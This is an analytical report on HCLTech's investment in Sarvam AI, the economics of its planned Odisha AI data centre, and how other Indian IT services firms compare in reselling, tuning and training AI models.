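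Testing the Latin script was sensible, because customers often write that way. Using another AI model, Gemini, as the judge is less reassuring, since native speakers might notice unnatural phrasing that it missed. Translated prompts may also differ from what Indian customers ask. Sarvam's later figures show how much the results depend on the choice of test. It reported that the original model scored just 30.1 on the Indian-language measure it used in November, while the new version scored 79.1.

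Sarvam's speech and document products are probably its best for HCLTech's Indian clients. *India's Sarvam AI Surges Ahead of Global AI Leaders*, an article from India's institute of chartered accountants (ICAI), reported that Sarvam Vision and the speech model Bulbul V3 had beaten Gemini and ChatGPT on tests designed around Indian needs. Artificial Analysis scored only Sarvam's text models in April, so their poor results don't apply to these products. Customers use the speech and document products heavily, which is some evidence of quality, though a low price could also explain it.

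A voice agent has to convert speech to text, work out a reply and then read it aloud. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole exchange succeeds only 86% of the time. Sarvam makes models for all three steps and can tune them together on the same accents and telephone lines. It also offers a version of its 105B model for conversation, with the slower step-by-step reasoning switched off.

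In early November Sarvam added Prism, a decision-making model that responds in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*. Prism is built on Sarvam's 105B model, and clients can customise it and run it on their own machines. A private model that does one job quickly is close to what HCLTech says its clients want.

### English-language work abroad

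A manufacturer in Ohio or a bank in London has little use for a Hindi tokeniser. Sarvam's knowledge of how to train models may be more valuable to these clients, and HCLTech could apply it to any open-weight model.

Sarvam has more experience tuning other companies' models than its emphasis on training from scratch suggests. It made Sarvam-M from a French model, and Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* describes how Sarvam turned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 into a translator for 22 Indian languages. This tuning drew criticism in 2025, but it is the service HCLTech would need for a client abroad.

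The November upgrade is further evidence of this skill. Sarvam's documentation still lists 12 trillion tokens for the model's first-stage training, so the improvement probably came from the later stages. A 31-point gain in nine months would be impressive if it holds up outside Sarvam's own tests, and it would be a good advertisement for the kind of work HCLTech wants to sell.

Sarvam has begun to offer this service itself through the platform it outlined in July. ANI's *Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models* (2026) reported that customers would start from new models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Sarvam planned a private trial in August and general release late in the year. But the product is for Indian languages and uses, so it does little for HCLTech's clients outside India.

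HCLTech may not need Sarvam in particular. Nvidia says its engineers worked with Sarvam to make the 30B model run four times as fast, with half of that gain coming from newer chips and a more compressed format. Sarvam is also publishing its training methods for the new 105B model, which will help HCLTech's rivals as much as HCLTech.

In November, HCLTech also agreed to build sovereign AI with Cohere, a Canadian model developer. Deccan Chronicle's *HCLTech and Cohere Partner to Build and Deliver Sovereign AI* (2026) reported that the two would combine document search and reasoning with models adapted to particular industries. The article's keywords mention the Canadian and German markets. The planned work overlaps heavily with what HCLTech said it wanted from Sarvam, which suggests that HCLTech does not expect Sarvam to meet that demand everywhere.

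There is no evidence yet of HCLTech and Sarvam working together outside India. The June announcement named no client for the planned models, and Faisal's account of the November model mentions no uses of it outside Sarvam's own products. Large companies can take more than six months to choose, test and install a new model, and many never let a supplier publish their names, so the lack of named clients is only weak evidence against the partnership.

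### Evidence that would settle the question

A blind test on a client's own work would be more useful than any public benchmark. The client would give the same real cases to a Sarvam model and an open-weight rival, both tuned with equal effort. Its staff would then grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

The sample would have to be large. In the earlier example from IT operations, the private model lost its whole cost advantage if it solved one fewer ticket in every hundred. If the two models' results differ on a tenth of tickets, reliably detecting a one-point difference in their success rates takes about 8,000 tickets, while a five-point difference takes about 300. A client with 100,000 tickets a month could collect 8,000 in three days, though grading them would take much longer.

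Repeat contracts would show whether clients value the result. HCLTech and Sarvam both have reasons to offer the first few clients generous terms, so a first contract is weak evidence. A client renewing at full price after a year, with free models available, would be much stronger evidence. Token Factory could provide another measure, because its customers can choose between Sarvam's model and seven others through the same connection. Sarvam could publish its model's share of the paid tokens.

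The planned model for agents, coding and cybersecurity matters most for HCLTech's clients abroad, because it is meant for the work Sarvam's current models are weakest at. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reported in July that Sarvam would price a model with more than a trillion parameters at a fifth of what global rivals charge. Training it will be harder to afford because Sarvam's discounted access to GPUs ended in March.

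A trillion-parameter model would be too large to serve as the small private model in HCLTech's design. At the same compression as the 65-gigabyte version of Sarvam 105B, it would take up about 620 gigabytes and need seven of the 96-gigabyte cards. HCLTech could use it for the harder requests that leave the client's network, where it would compete with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Sarvam could also use the model's answers to train smaller models that clients run themselves. Either use would depend on the model doing well in outside tests of coding and system repair, and on its price lasting beyond an introductory offer.

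## Will the planned data centres find customers?

Within six weeks of buying into Sarvam, HCLTech announced plans for AI data centres that would cost far more than its stake. Sarvam is a partner in the main project, so the value of the deal now depends partly on demand for computing. HCLTech has not named a customer. It could probably fill a small first centre by renting out GPUs, but filling one with the higher-margin services it is building the centres to sell would be much harder.

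### From ₹3,500 crore to ₹14,257 crore

On 13 July 2026, HCLTech (2026) announced that it would invest up to ₹3,500 crore, or about $370 million, in AI data centres that could eventually reach 50 megawatts of electrical power. The power a centre can supply limits how many computers it can run. w.media's *HCLTech to invest up to US$ 363 million* (2026) reports that the money would go through a new subsidiary and companies owned by that subsidiary.

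Eleven days later, HCLTech (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with Sarvam and the government of the eastern Indian state of Odisha. HCLTech would build its first AI data centre in the planned Odisha Sovereign AI Park in Bhubaneswar, the state capital. The project would cost ₹14,257 crore ($1.48 billion, as converted by GDN Online), nearly ten times what HCLTech paid for its Sarvam shares.

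HCLTech has not explained how the two sums relate, but it presented the Odisha project as a follow-up to the 13 July plan. That plan capped HCLTech's own investment at ₹3,500 crore, whereas the ₹14,257 crore is the cost of the whole project, "including financial assistance" from the state. HCLTech therefore probably intends to put in about a quarter of the money and raise the other ₹10,757 crore elsewhere. Neither HCLTech nor the state has published how much the state will contribute.

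The project grew out of an earlier plan of Sarvam's. On 6 February, Sarvam signed its own memorandum with Odisha for a $2.3 billion centre with about 25,000 GPUs, according to India TV's *Odisha to establish Sovereign AI Park* (2026). Lokmat Times' *Reimagining growth* described a 50-megawatt centre costing about ₹20,000 crore, with "significant capital investment incentives" from the state. Sarvam could not have paid for this alone, since its full $300 million funding round would have covered only 13% of the cost. HCLTech, a much richer company, backed the plan and through Sarvam gained a site and a willing state government.

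It is unclear whether HCLTech's centre replaces Sarvam's or forms part of it. BTW Media's *HCLTech plans AI data centre in Odisha* pointed out that the 50 megawatts in the February plan were for the whole park, and that HCLTech had not given the capacity of its own centre.

It is also only partly clear who will own the data centre. IANS's *Odisha signs landmark MoUs to drive tech revolution* (2026) reports that the state will set up the park and HCLTech will set up the data centre inside it with Sarvam. HCLTech's new subsidiaries will presumably own the centre, but the partners have not said whether Sarvam will own part of it, contribute money or only supply models.

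Progress since July has been limited to paperwork. IANS's *Odisha govt clears 27 industrial projects worth Rs 2.47 lakh crore* (2026) reported that a committee chaired by Odisha's chief minister approved 27 industrial projects at one meeting on 23 September. Business Standard's *Adani firm gets approval for ₹1.04 trillion Odisha data centre park* (2026) reported that HCLTech's centre was among them. The state has set aside about 140 acres at Tangiapada, on the edge of Bhubaneswar, with room for three data centres.

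HCLTech has not announced a construction start, a chip order, a power supply or an opening date for the data centre. The state expects the spending of nearly ₹15,000 crore to take five years. That total includes ₹730 crore for a separate delivery centre, an office for HCLTech's engineers. The Pioneer's *Odisha* (2026) reported that this office would house 5,000 people and open by 2028, so it has a clearer timetable than the data centre.

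### How much capacity the money buys

Analysts questioned the numbers as soon as HCLTech announced the first plan. On the July results call, Abhishek Bhandari of Nomura divided ₹3,500 crore by 50 megawatts and got about $7 million a megawatt. He said that was roughly the price of a colocation data centre, where the owner provides the building, power and cooling and tenants install their own computers. An AI data centre with its own GPUs costs far more.

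Vijayakumar replied that ₹3,500 crore would pay for "only a fraction" of the 50 megawatts, which was a long-term goal. HCLTech would add capacity gradually, using cash the business generated.

Sudheer Guntupalli of Kotak Mahindra Asset Management estimated that a complete AI data centre costs $60 million to $80 million a megawatt, and said 50 megawatts would need nearly ₹30,000 crore. Vijayakumar agreed that this was broadly right but did not expect HCLTech to invest anywhere near that much.

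At those prices, HCLTech's plans come to much less than 50 megawatts:

| Budget | Capacity at $80 million a megawatt | Capacity at $60 million a megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| ₹3,500 crore (about $370 million) | 4.6 megawatts | 6.2 megawatts |
| ₹14,257 crore (about $1.48 billion) | 18.5 megawatts | 24.7 megawatts |

The first budget would therefore buy roughly 5 to 6 megawatts, and the full Odisha project roughly 18 to 25. The price depends heavily on which chips HCLTech buys and what else it counts in the cost. Other projects planned for Odisha show how widely it varies:

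| Project | Planned cost | Capacity | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adani | ₹1.04 trillion | 1,000 megawatts | about $11 million |
| Sentraforge AI | ₹22,634 crore | 120 megawatts | about $20 million |
| Sarvam's February plan | $2.3 billion | 50 megawatts | $46 million |

Adani's figure is low probably because its tenants will bring most of the computers, while Sarvam's plan included GPUs. Sentraforge's cost also covers an office complex, so its data centre alone would cost less than the table shows. At the cost per megawatt in Sarvam's plan, HCLTech's $1.48 billion would buy about 32 megawatts, still well short of 50.

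Sarvam's plan calls for 50 megawatts for 25,000 GPUs, or 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, HCLTech's first 5 to 6 megawatts would support roughly 2,500 to 3,000 GPUs, fewer than the 4,096 the government made available to Sarvam for its existing models. The centre could run many small models, but it would be a poor place to train Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model.

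### Why HCLTech wants to own the computers

Vijayakumar responded to doubts about size by saying that HCLTech would not sell capacity alone. "For us, megawatt isn't the product, it is just the anchor", he told Ravi Menon of Axis Capital. He said 50 megawatts was enough to build a large business in small language models, though not in frontier models.

A colocation owner might rent space to a bank that installs its own servers. HCLTech would instead charge the bank for a complete working system, such as a model that checks loan documents, and earn more revenue per megawatt. Tata Consultancy Services has chosen colocation for its planned centres, according to a summary published with its *Earnings call transcript*.

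HCLTech probably knows how to run the centre. It works across more than 250 data centre sites worldwide, w.media reported, and it helps build AI data centres for large technology companies. But in those projects the client takes the risk that nobody will use the computers.

Gaurav Rateria, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked why an IT services company should own infrastructure now when it did not in the cloud era. Vijayakumar explained why clients might want private small models, but not why HCLTech should own the machines. Under the two-tier design, a client's small model runs on the client's own computers or in a private cloud, and neither needs a data centre in Odisha.

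There are better reasons for ownership. During a shortage, a company with its own GPUs can promise a client capacity on a fixed date. HCLTech could also share the equipment among several clients and keep the savings, whereas a cloud provider would charge it a margin on every hour. It could offer an Indian alternative to public bodies that refuse to use American cloud companies, though it could also do this by renting space from another Indian data centre owner.

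HCLTech would also be the centre's first customer, because it would use some of the capacity for its managed services contracts. That makes it easier to open the centre before outside demand is certain.

Data location rules help HCLTech in India, but similar rules abroad could limit what many foreign clients can send to the Odisha centre. For example, a German insurer could use the centre to test software on invented records but might have to keep its real medical claims in Europe. The centre therefore suits some of HCLTech's global work, but probably not the sensitive work for which it recommends private models.

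### Small models need few GPUs

Small models use little computing, which helps HCLTech's clients but makes a data centre harder to fill.

The client in the earlier IT operations example used 3 billion tokens a month. Suppose it needs four GPUs, which allows for busy hours and a spare. This is a cautious assumption for a small model on recent chips. HCLTech would need 625 such clients to fill the 2,500 GPUs in a 5-megawatt centre. If all 92 clients with AI Force in July bought a model of this kind, they would use 368 GPUs, about 15% of the centre.

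Larger clients and voice agents handling millions of calls would need more GPUs. Training would also take many, though a client that trains one model may not train another until the following year. HCLTech will probably have to rent some GPUs to customers who want computing and little else. Vijayakumar thinks this would be easy because the market is "heavily GPU starved", but that business is much closer to the capacity rental he wants to avoid.

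### Indian demand

HCLTech expects India's data centre capacity to grow from 1.8 gigawatts to between 5 and 7 gigawatts by 2030, w.media reported. Even if HCLTech built all 50 megawatts, it would supply only 1% to 1.6% of that growth. On the July call, Vijayakumar called India one of the most supply-constrained large markets. He also said global demand would triple by 2030, with AI responsible for about 70% of the increase.

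These numbers support the case for a small centre, but they come from a company that is about to sell capacity. The Indian forecast is also about how much companies will build, and they could build that much without finding enough customers.

Odisha wants the centre to serve its own departments, research institutions, start-ups and companies, according to the Chief Minister's Office's *Odisha Enters a New Era of AI and Digital Innovation* (2026). The Samikhsya's *Odisha AI Park* reported that the earlier plan described Sarvam's centre as the state's "AI public utility". That makes the state government the most likely early customer.

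Odisha's government is unlikely to be a large enough customer, however. According to Business Standard, it is also building its own data centre for ₹266.48 crore. That is less than 2% of the planned cost of HCLTech's. The state could rent computing for public services in the Odia language and still fill only a small part of HCLTech's building. If it also helps pay for the centre, its contract would be weak evidence that other customers would pay the same price.

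Sarvam is another possible tenant, since it needs GPUs and has lost its discounted access to the government's GPUs. It could rent computers from HCLTech for its inference service or to improve its smaller models. HCLTech would then receive rent from a company in which it had recently invested $150 million, and Sarvam could keep paying only as long as it could keep raising money or increase its sales.

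India's central government is also trying to attract foreign demand. In February it proposed a tax holiday for foreign cloud companies that serve customers from Indian data centres, although the centres would still pay tax on their own profits, according to PIB. This could bring a great deal of business to India, most of which would probably go to operators with hundreds of megawatts of capacity. HCLTech would also benefit if this demand filled data centres that would otherwise compete with it for tenants.

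### A crowded market

HCLTech will have plenty of nearby competition. Sentraforge plans its 120-megawatt "sovereign AI campus" on the same land at Tangiapada, so a buyer who wants Indian-owned computing in Odisha could go there instead. Adani's project would have a capacity of one gigawatt. If both companies build what they have proposed, they will supply between a fifth and a third of the growth HCLTech expects nationwide by 2030.

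Other states are competing for the same investment. Business Standard reported that Reliance Industries plans a ₹1.08 trillion AI data centre and undersea cable station in Andhra Pradesh, where Adani and Google have also announced a $15 billion project. Gujarat has set a target of 7.5 gigawatts and offers subsidies for construction, interest and electricity, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Gujarat government launches Data Centre Policy 2026-29*. Gujarat's target alone exceeds HCLTech's highest forecast for India's total capacity in 2030.

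Companies and states often announce more than they build, so adding up these plans would exaggerate the supply. Many of the large centres will serve American cloud companies, so they won't compete directly for an Indian insurer's business. They could still affect HCLTech's prices, because an insurer can rent a GPU from one of those cloud companies instead.

On the July call, Guntupalli raised the possibility of a global glut of AI data centres. He said companies had announced almost 100 gigawatts of them, and that SpaceX and Meta had begun to sell or lease some of their computing capacity. He asked how much of HCLTech's centre would have tenants, and what it would earn on its capital, if demand fell before it was fully running.

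Vijayakumar answered that big companies were probably renting out GPUs because the business was so lucrative. He said customers would use up HCLTech's small capacity "very, very quickly". SpaceX and Meta could be leasing out GPUs either because prices are high or because they have spare machines. Vijayakumar is right that a small centre can fill up in a growing market. But being small does not protect HCLTech from a fall in price, because larger suppliers set the rate that all suppliers can charge.

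HCLTech can limit its losses by building in stages. If the first 5 megawatts stay half empty, it can stop there, whereas a company that has started a gigawatt project has committed much more money.

### The cost of idle machines

An owner pays for a GPU whether or not anyone uses it, and the chip loses value as better ones appear. A centre's profit therefore depends on utilisation, the share of available hours that it sells. Sarvam's February plan works out at $92,000 per GPU, including the building and other equipment. Suppose that investment has to pay for itself in five years, and that electricity, staff and repairs cost $4,000 per GPU each year. The owner would need these average prices:

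| Share of hours sold | Price per GPU-hour to cover costs | Price per GPU-hour for a 15% return |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.84 | $4.59 |
| 70% | $3.65 | $5.90 |
| 50% | $5.11 | $8.26 |

The return is 15% a year on the original investment, before tax. The prices are somewhat too high for the later years because the building will outlast the first set of chips.

If the state of Odisha paid a quarter of the construction cost, an owner selling 70% of its hours could charge $4.59 an hour instead of $5.90 and still earn 15% on its own money. Without aid, it would have to sell 90% of its hours to earn the same return at that price. The size of the subsidy is therefore one of the most important unpublished facts about the project, as much for Odisha's taxpayers as for HCLTech's shareholders.

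On the same assumptions, the full $1.48 billion project would need about $360 million of revenue a year to cover its costs and about $580 million for a 15% return, which is more than HCLTech's annual revenue in India. Software and engineering fees would count towards the target, but HCLTech would have to subtract the cost of that work. The first ₹3,500 crore is much easier to justify, because it would need only about $145 million of revenue a year for the same return.

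### Paying for it without cutting the dividend

HCLTech distributes most of its profit. After paying dividends of ₹60 a share in the year to June 2026, it had only about $120 million of free cash flow left. In October it declared another interim dividend of ₹12 a share, IANS reported. Vijayakumar promised in July that the data centres would not come "at the expense of our stated payout policy".

HCLTech can keep that promise for the first phase. Its ₹3,500 crore equals about three years of the cash it has left after paying dividends, or 13% of its net cash. But the company has other uses for the money, including acquisitions such as Jaspersoft.

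The full Odisha project would be harder for HCLTech to pay for alone. It would cost $1.48 billion, or about $296 million a year if spread evenly over five years. To fund that from its cash flow, HCLTech would have to cut its payout from 93% of net income to about 84%. Paying from its reserves instead would use about half of them.

This is why HCLTech wants other people's money. On the July call, Vijayakumar described several sources:

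- **Suppliers.** Chip and equipment makers could help finance the hardware they sell.
- **Customers.** HCLTech could borrow against contracts in which clients promise to buy a certain amount of computing.
- **Lenders and investors.** Some of the funding could be a mix of debt and equity, perhaps raised by the new subsidiaries.

These arrangements would limit what HCLTech invests but not remove its risk. A lender to a new subsidiary may require HCLTech to guarantee the loan, and HCLTech would then owe the money if the tenants left. Commitments from customers are safer because they bring in revenue and make borrowing easier, but HCLTech has to find those customers first.

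Vijayakumar was not entirely clear about how many customer commitments HCLTech already had. In his prepared remarks he said the company was in "advanced discussions" to secure some committed use from the first day, but later on the same call he referred to "some of the commitments that we have for the initial investment". HCLTech may have had informal promises that it had not yet turned into contracts. It has not published the size of the commitments or named the clients.

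Even a full data centre would probably earn a lower return on capital than HCLTech's existing business, which would reduce the company's overall return. If HCLTech invested $370 million and earned 15% on it, the overall return would fall from 40.7% to about 39%. If it invested the whole $1.48 billion at the same 15%, the overall return would fall to about 35%. Shareholders might accept a lower return in exchange for growth.

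### Contracts, utilisation and returns

A signed contract from a customer with no other stake in the project would be the best early evidence of demand. For example, a bank that agreed to pay for 500 GPUs for three years, whether or not it used them, would take up a fifth of a 2,500-GPU centre. The same contract from Sarvam or the Odisha government would be weaker evidence, since both are partners in the project. BTW Media suggested watching for a contractor, an equipment order and a first phase of a stated size. Those would show that HCLTech was building, but not that it had customers.

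Once the centre opens, HCLTech should report utilisation separately for outside customers and its own contracts. It could fill every GPU with its own managed services work and still lose money if it charged those contracts less than the computing cost. A breakdown of outside revenue would also help, because HCLTech's case depends on selling models and engineering rather than renting GPUs.

Return on capital would then show whether the services had made up for the cost of the machines. HCLTech already reports this figure separately for its services and software businesses, and could do the same for data centres. The figure would be most useful if it included the subsidiaries' debt and was reported both with and without Odisha's assistance. If the first phase earned 15% without that assistance, and mostly from outside customers, HCLTech would have good reason to build the rest.

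## Are Indian IT firms moving into model development?

Most Indian IT firms are not moving into model development. Of the country's five largest IT services companies, only HCLTech has announced a stake in a developer of foundation models, and only Tech Mahindra has won a place in the government's programme to build them. The other three mainly choose, adapt and install models that others have trained.

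HCLTech has bought closer access to Sarvam's researchers, who still work for Sarvam. Agarwal presented the partnership as a way to combine HCLTech's reach among large companies with Sarvam's models, which leaves each company doing much the same work as before. These facts support a narrower reading than that of the two analysts on The Ken's podcast, who saw the deal as a sign that the industry was moving beyond applications.

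Other coverage from the same summer supports the narrower reading. *Indian IT industry wants to take on ‘unglamorous’ AI work* (Punit, 2026) described Indian companies' hopes of profiting from a move into installing AI for American clients. *Indian IT firms emerge as key partners for global AI labs* (IANS, 2026) covered an August report that found clients now worry less about what models can do and more about putting them to use. That makes Indian companies valuable partners to the AI labs but gives them little reason to train competing models.

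### Reselling, tuning, training and funding

An IT services company can get involved with models in four ways, which differ greatly in cost and difficulty:

| Step | What the company does | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Reselling | Connects another developer's model to a client's systems | Engineers who know the client |
| Tuning | Adjusts an existing model using data from a client or industry | Good data and some specialists |
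| Training from scratch | Builds a new model, starting from random parameters | Many GPUs and a research team |
| Funding | Buys shares in a company that trains models | Cash |

Only training models from scratch makes a company a model developer like Sarvam. Tuning an existing model can produce a valuable one, but the company still depends on whoever releases the base model. Funding a developer takes no technical ability, and Sarvam's shareholders also include IndiGo Ventures, the investment arm of an airline.

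By early December 2026 the five companies had reached these points:

| Company | Reselling | Tuning | Training from scratch | Funding a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | On offer to clients | None announced | About $150 million in Sarvam |
| TCS | Anthropic, Mistral | Planned with Mistral | None announced | None announced |
| Infosys | Anthropic and others | Four small models | Unclear for its small models | None announced |
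| Tech Mahindra | Works with Nvidia's software | Probably its newest Hindi model | An earlier, smaller Hindi model | None announced |
| Wipro | Anthropic, OpenAI | No model announced | None announced | None announced |

HCLTech is funding a model developer without first training a foundation model itself. It is teaching staff to build small models, and if they later trained one from scratch without Sarvam's help, HCLTech would be developing models as well as funding a developer.

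### TCS: data centres and a partnership with Mistral

TCS has committed far more money to AI than HCLTech has, but mostly for data centres. On 20 November 2025, TCS announced that the American investment firm TPG would invest up to ₹8,820 crore, or about $1 billion, in HyperVault, its data centre business. TPG would own between 27.5% and 49% of HyperVault. Together, the two companies committed up to ₹18,000 crore, in addition to debt. TCS's part could reach ₹9,180 crore, more than six times what HCLTech paid for its Sarvam shares.

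HyperVault's plans have since grown. On 5 September 2026 TCS announced that the business had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to 1 gigawatt, on which HyperVault and its partners expect to spend up to ₹70,000 crore. That is ₹70 crore (a little over $7 million) a megawatt, roughly the cost of a colocation centre. TCS intends to lease the space to AI developers and large cloud companies, which would train models there. It had secured only the land as of September, and plans to build in phases as customers sign up.

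TCS works with partners on AI models. TCS's *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call* (2026) records two agreements from the April to June quarter. The agreement with Anthropic gives TCS early access to Claude and 50,000 licences, and the two companies will create products for particular industries. TCS will also work with Mistral, the French developer, to "build sovereign and custom AI models for enterprises". This is very similar to what HCLTech wants from Sarvam, but TCS announced no purchase of Mistral shares.

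TCS's chief executive, K Krithivasan, told analysts that most clients would use several models, for instance "one LLM plus many SLMs", and would need help deciding which tasks to run on their own machines. HCLTech's two-tier design rests on the same expectation. On the call, TCS's executives described the company's job as helping clients choose technology and fit it into their existing systems, and did not announce a foundation model of their own.

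### Infosys: small models and a choice of large ones

Infosys started on small models before HCLTech made them part of its strategy. In January 2025 its chief executive, Salil Parekh, told analysts that the company had built four, for banking, IT operations, cybersecurity and general business use. The IT operations model is for the same kind of work that HCLTech plans to do, sorting and repairing faults in clients' systems. Infosys has not published separate revenue for these models, so it is hard to tell whether clients pay for them or receive them as part of a larger contract.

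Infosys relies on other companies for larger models. In February 2026 it agreed to combine Anthropic's Claude with Topaz, its collection of AI services and software. Anthropic named telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and software development as the target industries. The Core's *India's AI ambition meets analog limits* interpreted the agreement as a sign that Infosys meant to be "the jockey, not the horse".

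Gandharv's *Infosys Q2 Earnings* (2026) reports that in October Parekh similarly called Infosys an "ecosystem integrator" that works with the developers of both open-weight and closed models. Its Topaz Fabric software lets clients move between models and control how many tokens they use. Infosys also uses several language models in Finacle, its banking software, partly to keep costs down, according to Business Standard's *AI helps Infosys' Finacle suite reduce friction in its sales process* (2026).

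This approach is selling well. Infosys earned about $540 million from AI in July to September, which was 10.5% of its $5.145 billion revenue and 29% more than in the previous quarter. HCLTech's advanced AI revenue grew 28.4% in the same quarter. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) points out that the companies define AI revenue differently, but the growth rates suggest that an Indian IT services company can expand its AI business quickly without owning part of a model developer.

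### Tech Mahindra: models of its own

Tech Mahindra has gone furthest towards developing models. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in Delhi that a small Indian team had no hope of competing with OpenAI in training foundation models, though it should try anyway. CP Gurnani, who then ran Tech Mahindra, replied online that he accepted the challenge. This led to Project Indus, a Hindi model with about 1.2 billion parameters, which the company released in 2024.

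Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission* lists Tech Mahindra among eight organisations that the government's IndiaAI Mission chose in September 2025 to build models. The others included the analytics company Fractal and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

Tech Mahindra launched its next model on 20 February 2026 at the government summit where Sarvam's founders also spoke, according to Elets News Network's *Tech Mahindra Launches Hindi-First Education LLM at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). The model has 8 billion parameters and teaches school subjects such as physics in Hindi. Tech Mahindra built it with Nvidia's software, which it also used to generate half a billion tokens of artificial training text because good Hindi material was scarce.

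It is unclear whether Tech Mahindra trained this model from scratch or tuned an existing one. Particle News' *Tech Mahindra and NVIDIA launch Hindi-first education LLM under Project Indus* mentions a report that the company started from Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Neither Tech Mahindra nor Nvidia has confirmed the report, but the two models are the same size, and half a billion tokens is very little text for training from scratch. Sarvam used 24,000 times as much for its 105B model, though Tech Mahindra also used other text and has not given the total. If the report is right, Tech Mahindra went from training a very small model to tuning a somewhat larger one. Tuning would be a sensible way to make a tutor for schools, but it would weaken the company's claim to be a model developer.

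Tech Mahindra may follow its 8-billion-parameter education model with one 125 times the size. Open Source For You's *Tech Mahindra Builds 1-Trillion-Parameter Sovereign LLM* describes the larger model, but Tech Mahindra has not announced its completion. The company's account of its role in the IndiaAI Mission focuses on the education model.

The government also does not seem to rely on IT services companies for its main results. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported in July that the number of proposals chosen for support had grown to 20, 12 for large models and 8 for small ones. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave parliament three notable examples, from Sarvam, the speech company Gnani.AI and BharatGen. Another set of models, Chariot-1, came out in November. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) names the developer as Chariot Artificial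 Intelligence, another specialist company.

### Wipro: the least to show

Wipro promised in July 2023 to invest $1 billion in AI over three years, including staff training, technology and acquisitions. Those three years have passed, and Wipro has not announced a foundation model. In February 2025 it also committed $200 million to Wipro Ventures, its start-up fund, through which it could buy a stake in a model developer.

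For now, Wipro mainly resells other companies' models. HDFC SKY's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Shutdown* (2026) lists it with TCS, Infosys and HCLTech among the companies whose services rely on Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. EconoTimes found no AI revenue figure in Wipro's October results comparable to those of the other three. Wipro's IT services revenue was flat from the previous quarter and it had 6,716 fewer employees, whereas all three rivals grew. Weak sales make a costly research programme harder to defend to shareholders, but they also make the need for a new source of growth more urgent.

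### No second buyer yet

HCLTech does not appear to have started a trend. None of its four rivals had announced a stake in a foundation model developer by early December 2026, almost six months after the Sarvam deal, though they had had time to make at least a small investment. Sarvam's August fundraising offered an easy opportunity, but Sarvam named no other IT services company among the investors.

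Six months is a short time for a large company to agree on an acquisition, and HCLTech's involvement may have put rivals off Sarvam in particular. But TCS, Infosys and HCLTech all signed or expanded agreements with model developers during 2026, so they were making decisions about AI quickly, and they usually chose contracts over acquisitions.

### Why these companies left training to others

Shareholders expect to receive most of these companies' profits. HCLTech pays out 93% of its net income. Infosys has a policy of returning about 85% of its free cash flow over five years, and in September 2025 its board approved a share buyback of ₹18,000 crore, more than twelve times the cost of HCLTech's Sarvam stake. TCS told investors in July that its policy of returning "substantial free cash flows" had not changed. Its finance chief, Samir Seksaria, added that investors were sometimes apprehensive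 about new spending because the company was already so profitable.

The way the companies grow also discourages them from developing models. TCS hired 14,000 graduates in April to June 2026. It can train them in a few months and then charge clients for their work, and it can hire fewer people the next year if demand falls. A model developer spends the money before knowing whether anyone wants the result. Managers who have spent their careers matching staff to signed contracts have little experience of that risk.

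An IT services company with its own model would also compete with its partners, and it would have a greater conflict of interest when advising clients than HCLTech has through its stake in Sarvam. Anthropic or Google might be slower to offer early access to a rival developer. But Anthropic signed a partnership with HCLTech four months after the Sarvam deal, so the risk may be smaller than it seems.

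### Research budgets

Large Indian IT services companies typically report research spending of about 1% of revenue. *Will AI Wipe Out The I.T Industry?* (2026) reports that Infosys had revenue of $20.2 billion in the year to March 2026, and 1% of that would be about $200 million. OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, The Information reported.

| | Revenue | Research spending | Share of revenue |
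|---|---|---|---|
| Infosys, year to March 2026 | $20.2 billion | about $200 million, if 1% | 1% |
| OpenAI, January to June 2025 | $4.3 billion | $6.7 billion | 156% |

OpenAI was spending Infosys's assumed yearly budget every five or six days. Infosys could not close that gap with its own cash. It had free cash flow of $3.7 billion, of which its payout policy would leave about $555 million, enough for roughly two weeks of OpenAI's research. Even if Infosys cancelled every dividend and buyback, its free cash flow would have covered less than a third of a year's spending at OpenAI's rate. OpenAI could spend more than it earned because its investors covered the loss, but shareholders in Indian IT companies would not tolerate similar losses.

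Infosys, TCS and HCLTech could each afford to develop a model like Sarvam's. The computing for Sarvam's 30B and 105B models would have cost about $26 million at full price, less than 1% of Infosys's free cash flow for the year. Researchers, data and failed experiments would add a great deal, but even ten times the computing cost would be only 7% of that cash flow.

Lack of money explains why Indian IT companies have not tried to match OpenAI, but not why they have left mid-sized models to start-ups. The better explanation for that is that they can download a free, often more capable model of similar size and have their engineers tune it. HCLTech's stake in Sarvam cost about 1% of its revenue, roughly what a company of its size would normally spend on research in a year.

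### The argument over "one more LLM"

Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys chairman, is the best-known opponent of building large models in India. In 2024 he argued that the country should become the "use-case capital of the world" rather than build "one more LLM", according to Business Today's *Why Nandan Nilekani is facing social media heat after US Anthropic curbs* (2026). He has kept to this view, telling a policy forum in New Delhi in August 2026 that AI infrastructure would become a commodity and that the value would move to applications, according to IANS's *India to Lead AI Revolution* (2026).

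Nilekani's critics think his approach repeats the outsourcing industry's old habits. Business Today's *IT services sales mindset* (2026) takes its title from a phrase that the head of technology for generative AI at Amazon's cloud business in Singapore used in response to Nilekani in the spring. The executive thinks the methods that won India its outsourcing business in the 1990s and 2000s may no longer be enough.

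The American export controls of June greatly intensified the quarrel. The author Rajiv Malhotra warned of digital slavery to Western technology, while Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of Infosys, defended companies such as TCS and called frontier models a massive bubble. ThePrint's *AI bubble vs digital colonisation* describes an unusually bitter exchange between the two men, who are usually on the same political side.

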